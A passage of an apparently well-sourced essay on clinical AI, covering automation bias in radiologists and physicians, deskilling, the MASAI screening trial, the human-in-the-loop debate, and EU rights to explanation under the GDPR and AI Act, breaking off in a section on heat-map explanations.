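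Experienced readers thus seem better at resisting a false alarm than at noticing a cancer the software has missed. Similarly, in Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the cases with false alarms as unremarkable when unaided, but only 23% when they saw the alarms. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. This may be because an alarm draws the reader to a spot she can inspect, whereas a missed cancer could be anywhere in the image. The woman with the lung nodule was in the more dangerous position, because her radiologist had to disagree with a reassuring rating.

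The eye-tracking explains less about the missed cancers than some commentators think. The readers' visual search contracted, as Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, which seems small next to a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists further limitations that Taib and colleagues acknowledged, including the readers' limited experience with such software.

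The same change in behaviour can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Searching less where the software marks nothing saves time and usually does no harm, but it is a mistake when the software has missed a cancer there.

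### Language models and trained physicians

Written advice can mislead physicians too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

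All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training did not fully protect them from ChatGPT's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

More specific warnings do seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and a number rating its recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence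 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The approach works only if the other models recognise the error, and they may recognise errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

Pesapane recommends the simpler precaution of forming an opinion before looking at the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers some support, describing an experiment in which physicians deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation first. But deferring helps when the advice is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 American physicians. Those who saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave theirs first scored 82%. The score with conventional resources alone was 75%. The difference between the two orders was not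 significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

When physicians submitted their opinions first, the AI was unexpectedly influenced by them. In a sample of these cases, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. An AI that has read the physician's opinion therefore does not provide an independent second opinion. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after physicians in this group consulted the AI. Everett and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating because they used written cases rather than patients.

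Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference. This suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do on the rare occasion when an assessment was wrong.

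Some of this may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice and were told it came from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the source matters little, a second doctor who has seen the first one's opinion is also a weak check.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who is supposed to correct a machine must be able to do the task herself, and she may get worse at it if the machine usually does it for her. The main evidence for this, and the only direct evidence that Sánchez's search found, is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,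 in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software.

The endoscopists may have become less attentive without the prompts, but the study cannot establish this. Patients were not randomised, and those who had a colonoscopy without the software may have differed before and after it was introduced. Seasonal variation or other changes over time could also have contributed. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss would last.

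Endoscopists find more adenomas with the software. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, they found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with such software and in 40.4% without it. A hospital could therefore do better while the software is running and worse when it fails, which matters wherever the clinician is meant to be the backup.

### The MASAI trial

These experiments concern individual decisions, many of them made under artificial conditions. The best evidence on whole screening programmes comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial whose final results appeared in 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomly assigned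 each woman's mammogram to go either to two radiologists, the standard procedure, or first to AI software.

The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

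The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years if there is no next one. Some are cancers that a reader overlooked. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier report on the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
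| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, which follows almost directly from the design. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so 100 mammograms needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

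AusDoc's headline is too strong. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and they did. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). However, sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so detecting cancers that would never have caused the woman problems (overdiagnosis) would also raise it. MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

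Even so, it is strong evidence that this way of using AI can halve the reading for most mammograms without missing noticeably more cancers. Detection was also higher with AI in routine use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in Germany found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without, and that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. These studies were not randomised, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

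### How a programme can improve although its readers are swayed

MASAI is consistent with the experiments. The radiologists in the trial may well have missed some cancers because the software scored them low, while finding more cancers overall because it drew attention to others.

How the two effects balance depends mainly on how often the software is wrong. In Taib's test set, it had missed 14 of 40 cancers. If readers' sensitivity falls by 32 points on those 14, it falls by about 11 points over all 40, and the software would have to raise it by 17 points on the other 26 to make up for this. Now suppose that the software misses only one cancer in ten. The same fall then costs 3 points overall, and a gain of less than 4 points on the remaining cancers is enough to compensate. (The calculation treats Taib's medians as averages, so it is only an illustration.)

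In MASAI, two radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers, so the software could mislead some readers and still be an improvement. The trial kept the second radiologist for the roughly one-tenth of mammograms with the highest scores, so the labour savings came from the rest.

Screening programmes can also prevent the software from influencing the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' independence but does not reduce their initial reading, whereas MASAI reduced reading mostly by dropping the second reader.

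MASAI's good average results are little comfort to a woman whose cancer the software scored as low risk and whose only reader agreed. A second radiologist might have found the cancer. The programme can cite the trial to justify its policy to her, but the trial doesn't show whether her reader was careful, or whether a careful reader would have seen the cancer.

### How rarely an error comes up

Suppose the software errs in 1 case in 100 and a radiologist reads 30 cases an hour. On average, she would see an error about every 3.3 hours, or 2.4 times in an eight-hour day. If errors occur at random, she would see none on about one day in eleven. At the same pace, the radiologists in the main part of Dratsch's experiment would have seen a wrong rating about every seven minutes.

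Cancers missed by the software are rarer still. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If the software missed one in ten of these, a radiologist would see one such case every 1,250 mammograms, or every 42 hours of reading. If she missed it too, she might not find out for two years, if at all.

The reader's experience therefore gives her good reason to trust the software and almost no practice in catching its mistakes. She is in much the same position as the operator in the cheese factory, whose alert was almost never wrong. If she is told to stay vigilant, she has to treat each of more than a thousand reassuring results as if it might be the wrong one, at a pace that makes this difficult. In Taib's study, the median reading time with the software was 25 seconds for a mammogram on which it had marked nothing and 34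 seconds for one on which it had marked four or more areas.

### The 2026 dispute over the human in the loop

Regulators nevertheless rely on clinicians to catch errors. In 2026, several groups of authors argued over whether they should.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen think that human judgement can protect patients, but only under certain conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their commentary. A clinician needs four things:

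- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- the practical ability to intervene.

They want hospitals to provide for these at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, so that safety does not depend on individuals staying alert.

Oversight seems to need these conditions, but the experiments suggest that they are not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, training in using language models, and complete freedom to reject the advice, but they still did worse when some of it was wrong. A clinician with general knowledge of a system knows roughly how often it errs, but she also needs some sign that it is wrong about the patient in front of her. The traffic lights in the later trial gave physicians such a sign, which may be why they helped.

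*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) is more critical, arguing that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In one example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but the software rates it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the rating, her patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The example shows how incentives and workload might lead a doctor to defer to software she thinks is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

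In a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight largely symbolic. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces the viewpoint's summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the constraints on clinicians' time and harms that a single reviewer is badly placed to detect, such as those affecting people in several disadvantaged groups at once. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that a program under-rates disease in a whole group. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose to treat AI as one input among several in clinical deliberation, to give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy them.

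MASAI showed that radiologists with AI do at least as well as radiologists without it. This does not refute the charge that oversight is symbolic, because the trial did not measure how much the radiologists contributed. Measuring that would have required a group of women whose mammograms were read by the software alone.

That comparison is central to the most radical position in the dispute, that clinicians may make good software worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla defended this position in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, but worsened them when the AI alone outperformed people.

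Suppose the software is right in 99 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 95. If she always follows her own opinion, the final decision is wrong five times in 100 instead of once. To improve on the software, she has to correct more errors than she introduces, but there is only one error to correct and 99 right answers to spoil. Emanuel and colleagues blame the poor results partly on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject advice from a machine even when they know it is more accurate. A doctor can have both algorithm aversion and automation bias. She may reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next because she can't tell them apart.

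The evidence for leaving clinicians out is still weak for real clinical practice, because most of it comes from simulated examinations, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. Results also vary with how people and software work together. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same written cases. Everett and colleagues used identical cases with a system designed for collaboration, and found no significant difference between the physicians who used it and the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI, and calls for studies in live clinics. Two of the four *JAMA* authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested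 in it and in OpenAI.

Much of the disagreement is about clinicians checking one output at a time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results across many patients and can retrain the system or change how people use it.

Systemic oversight could address some of the problems that an individual radiologist cannot solve. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of mammograms representative of its own patients. These tests would reveal whether an update to the software or the mammography machine had increased the error rate, an increase that experienced radiologists might not notice. Sánchez suggests also measuring how often clinicians overrule the software and how well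 they perform without it. Nobody has yet shown that these checks prevent harm, but a hospital that carried them out would know whether its readers could still catch a cancer that the software had missed.

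## The right to explanation in European law

Regular tests would show a hospital how well its readers and software perform together, but not why the software gave a low risk rating to the woman whose lung cancer was missed. If she lives in the European Union, finds out that software rated her nodule, and asks the hospital to explain the rating, two EU laws might give her a right to an explanation: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024.

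### What the GDPR offers

The rating itself is the easiest thing for her to obtain. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to the personal data that an organisation holds about them, including data it generated, such as a score. She doesn't have to show that a machine made the decision. If the hospital stored the rating, she can see it and check that the software used the right patient's details, but she learns only what the software concluded.

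To learn why, she has to rely on Article 22 and the information duties linked to it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
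- the person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Even where an exception applies, an automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to inform people without waiting for a request, and under Article 13 it must do so when it collects their data. Article 15 requires it to answer when they ask. In both cases it must disclose that it uses automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". If Article 22 applied to the nodule rating, the woman should have heard about the software around the time of her scan, when she could still have asked for a second opinion.

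None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create rights by themselves.

Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the right existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the dispute. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, arguing that Article 22 is about not being subject to certain decisions and that the recital is not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that this was the wrong way to frame the question, because the rights had to work together and, in practice, together required an explanation.

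*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) shared some of the doubts. It read Article 22 as mainly allowing people to stop automated processing until a human reviews the decision. But it also suggested that the restrictions in Article 22 might not all apply to Article 15, in which case a patient could ask about the software's logic even when a doctor made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores, but not this point.

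### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives these estimates to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the company gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

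In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision because it played "a determining role" in what the bank did.

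The CJEU was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain anything because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This is the problem of many hands described in the first section.

On the day of the Schufa judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the ruling extended to many AI systems, including software that analyses which patients are suitable for a medical study. In the commissioner's view, a person who makes the final decision must have the expertise and time to scrutinise the software's proposal, and must be able to understand and override it. Otherwise, the organisation may use the software only under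 the exceptions in Article 22. Courts do not have to follow this interpretation.

### Does the nodule rating count?

The woman could argue that the hospital relied on the rating as heavily as the banks relied on SCHUFA's scores. She had no follow-up scan because the rating was low, so her cancer went unnoticed for eighteen months. This effect on her health seems at least as significant as being refused a loan.

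The hospital has two replies. One is that SCHUFA concerned separate companies, whereas the hospital ran the software and made the decision itself, so there was no gap to close. This reply is not very strong, because the CJEU based its conclusion on the wording of Article 22 and mentioned the gap only in support of it.

The other reply is better. A bank that receives a credit score usually cannot check it, but the radiologist had the scan in front of her. If she examined it properly and reached her own conclusion, the rating may not have determined her decision.

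Suppose the hospital's records show that radiologists accept 98 of every 100 low ratings. They could be deferring to the software, as the banks did in SCHUFA, or they could be checking each scan carefully and agreeing with a program that is usually right. A court would therefore have to find out how long the radiologist spent on the scan, whether she saw the rating before forming an opinion, and what happened when radiologists disagreed with the software.

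The answer is clearer for partially automated systems, which *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right...* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) places between decision support and full automation, such as a future AI insulin pump. These systems make the decision but require human input in certain cases. For instance, one might classify images and show a doctor only the borderline ones. Patients whose images no doctor sees have a good case under Article 22, even if other patients of the same hospital do not.

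In a screening programme that copied the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist would read every mammogram, but the software's score alone would determine whether a second radiologist read it too. A woman whose only reader missed a cancer could argue that assigning her a single reader was an automated decision about her, separate from the reading itself. The programme could answer that a single reader supported by AI did at least as well as two readers in the trial, so losing the second reader was no significant disadvantage. Neither of the CJEU's judgments settles whether her argument would succeed.

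If the woman with the nodule won, she would be entitled to an explanation and might also claim compensation under the GDPR. The CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so the hospital's use of the rating would have been illegal unless it had her explicit consent or could point to a suitable law. A hospital therefore has a strong reason to insist that its radiologists make the decisions. It also has a reason to give them enough time, because a purely formal approval may not keep it outside Article 22.

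### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

The second case began in Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

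An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK would need the data about her, the formula, the value each factor received in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have other scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision came about and of its result. Like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

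The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use them. But an organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK the extent to which different data about her would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

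An explanation of the nodule's rating might read: "The software used your scan, your age and your smoking history. It rated the nodule as low risk. If the nodule had been 9 millimetres instead of 5, the rating would have been intermediate." The woman would learn which facts mattered and could check them. If the nodule was in fact 8 millimetres, or she had smoked for twenty years and the record said she never had, she would have grounds to contest the rating.

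This works well for software that calculates a risk from a short list of measurements. It is harder for a neural network that works directly from an image, because its developer may not be able to name the feature that would have changed the result. Methods for explaining such networks can produce plausible accounts that don't match what the network did, as Ankolekar (2026) notes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*. Such an account would not meet the requirement to describe the principles actually applied, even if the patient found it convincing.

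The duty to explain falls on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. For the nodule rating, this would normally be the hospital, although the developer knows far more about the software. EU law on medical devices helps only with general facts. According to *Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices* (2024), the instructions supplied with a device must cover its purpose, performance and remaining risks. They do not cover its output for one patient. A hospital that may have to explain a rating should therefore make sure, before buying the software, that the developer will help.

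The developer may object that the details are trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal such secrets, but the CJEU ruled that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. The organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore examine the lung software's inner workings while the patient received only a summary. This protects the developer, but it could be slow, and a woman who has just learned about the rating may need another scan before there is a ruling.

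Authorities enforce these rights. The Hamburg data protection commissioner's interim report, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), describes fine proceedings against a company over people's rights in automated decisions. The company worked to improve how it handled requests concerning those rights.

A legally adequate explanation may still do little to help a patient. Ankolekar cites an estimate that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and notes that even well-educated people struggle with probabilities. Technical detail can overwhelm patients, who may then defer to the doctor. Ankolekar recommends telling them what the system advises, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Developers could test an explanation by asking patients about these points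 afterwards.

These suggestions serve a somewhat different purpose from the GDPR. To contest a decision, a patient needs to know what the software did with her data, but when she is deciding whether to have another scan, she may learn more from how often nodules with a low rating turn out to be cancer.

### How a clinician's involvement can remove the claim

Most clinical AI is decision support, and Article 22 generally doesn't apply when a clinician really makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox because human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can weaken their legal claim to an explanation. If the lung software had sent the woman home by itself, she would have been entitled to know why, but since a radiologist agreed with it, she may not have that right.

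This is acceptable when the radiologist's own reasons are a good substitute for the software's. A radiologist who studied the scan, judged the nodule harmless and then saw that the software agreed can give the patient the real reasons for the decision. If she clicked "accept" without looking, she has no reasons to give, but SCHUFA suggests that the rating was then itself the decision, so Article 22 may apply after all.

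The difficult case is a radiologist who looked at the scan but saw it differently because of the AI's low rating. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, British mammogram readers read every image but caught far fewer cancers when the software had missed them. A radiologist influenced in this way might sincerely tell the patient that the nodule looked harmless, unaware that the AI had changed her judgment. Ankolekar observes that such an explanation may reflect the AI's conclusion instead of an independent assessment. The patient then gets an incomplete explanation, though the law may regard the radiologist's review as genuine.

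The woman would also have trouble proving that the rating determined the decision. She needs to know how long the radiologist looked at the scan and how often radiologists at the hospital overrule the software, which the hospital knows but she does not. A data protection authority can demand this information, since the GDPR gives authorities access to whatever they need for an investigation, but she first has to know enough to complain.

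### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a right to explanation that applies even when a human takes part in the decision. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission left this right out of its original proposal because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions, and existing law to deal with the rest. This meant relying mainly on oversight before use. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for a right to explanation and takes some credit for its inclusion. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC insists that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively.

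The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer, such as a hospital, has made a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider its impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

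Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely". AlgoSoc concludes that its right to explanation can cover systems that only advise as well as those that determine the outcome, and so could fill a considerable gap in the GDPR. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, expects it to add less, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment interpreted the GDPR's right broadly. For decision support, AlgoSoc's view is more persuasive because the GDPR's right, though it may be extensive, helps only people subject to a decision covered by Article 22.

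Both agree that an account of the system's role could be valuable. In the nodule case, the hospital would have to say whether the radiologist saw the rating before or after reading the scan. It would also have to say that, under its own rule, a low rating meant no follow-up. If the woman wants to know who is responsible, this would help her more than a description of the software's logic. Radtke points out that such information may also help people bring other claims, for instance over a defective product.

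Unfortunately for her, Article 86 probably does not cover the lung software. The AI Act has two main routes into the high-risk category. Diagnostic software usually gets there as a medical device, a regulated product under Annex I. Annex III lists uses of AI instead, and Article 86 mentions only that list. Point 5 of Annex III, as adopted in 2024, includes three uses in healthcare or close to it:

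- systems with which public authorities, or others on their behalf, evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare;
- systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
- systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help, and systems for triaging emergency patients.

van Kolfschooten writes that Article 86 explicitly excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. That is right for most diagnostic devices but slightly too broad, because the article doesn't mention medical devices at all. Emergency triage software could be both a medical device and a system listed in Annex III, and then the right should apply. Ankolekar makes the opposite mistake, presenting the Act as a basis for explanations of AI recommendations in general, including those of medical devices, without mentioning the restriction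 to Annex III.

The table shows how the two rights seem to apply to some clinical uses. The last column extends judgments about credit scores to medicine, so it is less certain than the middle one.

| Use | Article 86 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software rates a lung nodule and a radiologist reads the scan | Probably not | Only if the rating largely determines the decision |
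| Software clears most images and shows a doctor the borderline ones | Probably not | Probably, for patients whose images no doctor sees |
| An insulin pump sets doses by itself | Probably not | Probably |
| Software ranks patients in an emergency department and a nurse confirms the order | Yes | Only if the ranking largely determines the order |
| A public authority uses software to help decide who is eligible for care | Yes | Only if the output largely determines the decision |

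So a patient who waited too long in an emergency department could ask what part the software played, but one whose cancer the software missed could not. The patients' interests don't seem to justify this difference, since both may have suffered serious harm from a decision that a clinician made with the help of software.

Even Annex III has exceptions. AlgoSoc warns that a provider can avoid the high-risk category by arguing that its system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. This should be difficult for triage software because, under the Act as adopted in 2024, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's health.

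Article 86 may not be of use to anyone yet, and patients would be unwise to count on it before December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The right depends on there being a high-risk system, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the right's practical reach follows the postponed timetable. A patient could argue that Article 86 is unaffected, because it is in the chapter on post-market monitoring and market surveillance, not the one containing the high-risk duties, and the European Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to it.

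### A right for patients

van Kolfschooten would start from what patients need instead of from credit scoring. Decisions in healthcare can affect a person's body and life directly, and patients are often dependent on the people treating them. Yet when van Kolfschooten surveyed European patients' rights in 2024, none of them clearly allowed a patient to refuse automated medical decision-making.

None of the existing rights fully protects patients when AI is used in their care. Patients have a right to adequate information, but it is unclear whether doctors must disclose every use of AI, and patients cannot refuse software they don't know about. France has its own duty to inform patients. The right to physical integrity allows a patient to refuse surgery by an autonomous robot, but it does not oblige the hospital to offer her a human surgeon, so she may have to choose between the robot and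 no operation. Medical confidentiality does not help either, because doctors can already share a patient's information within the treatment team without telling her, and the same exception might cover software.

van Kolfschooten therefore proposes a "health-conformant" reading of Article 22 that would strengthen patients' rights. The underlying idea, which comes from bioethics, is that patients should in certain circumstances be able to refuse AI in their care, including systems that only assist a doctor. Using the GDPR for this has practical advantages. It applies across the EU, authorities already enforce it, and it requires organisations to give people workable means of exercising their rights.

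Systems that only assist clinicians would be hard to fit under an article that covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The SCHUFA judgment extends that word to outputs that largely determine the decision, but not to software that a clinician really treats as one piece of advice. Legislators might have to create a right to explanation for such systems explicitly.

Refusal also has drawbacks. Radiologists with AI support in the MASAI trial found more cancers, so a woman who opts out of the software might be choosing a less sensitive examination. A programme that has dropped its second readers would still need some for women who refuse. Patients may already refuse treatment that would benefit them, so neither drawback is a decisive objection, but both are reasons to tell patients how well the software performs when offering the choice.

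A right to refuse would not replace a right to explanation. The woman with the nodule might well have accepted the software if asked beforehand, because it may have been the better option on average. She would still want to know afterwards why it had classified her nodule as low risk.

### Proposed changes, and disclosure laws elsewhere

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This clarification matters more to banks than to public hospitals, which rarely treat patients under the kind of contract that the exception covers. The European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments when the amendments to the AI Act took effect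 in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights intact (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Britain has already rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. It permits such decisions more freely than before, but keeps tight limits on those that use health data. Organisations must still inform people about significant automated decisions and let them contest them. Some American states require disclosure instead of explanation. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, California's AB 3030 requires the health provider to label the message and tell the patient how to reach a human. The duty does not apply if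 a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so here too a clinician's involvement reduces what the patient is entitled to know. Texas's SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Under that law, the woman would have known that she had been rated, though not why her rating was low.

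## Do explanations help clinicians judge AI advice?

Explanations might help clinicians as well as patients. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. If the radiologist could see why the software rated the nodule as low risk, she might notice if the reason was bad. The readers in the mammography experiments had little to warn them that the software was wrong about a particular woman, and an explanation might provide that warning.

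### Heat maps and importance scores

Nobody can read reasons directly from the millions of numbers inside a neural network, so engineers usually compute an explanation separately. For medical images, the explanation is most often a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output.

Grad-CAM is a widely used method for making such maps. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid and records how strongly each of many learned visual patterns is present in each square. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would rise if pattern k became slightly stronger. This gives the pattern a weight, w_k. If A_k is the strength of pattern k in a given square, the heat in that square is

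max(0, Σ w_k A_k).
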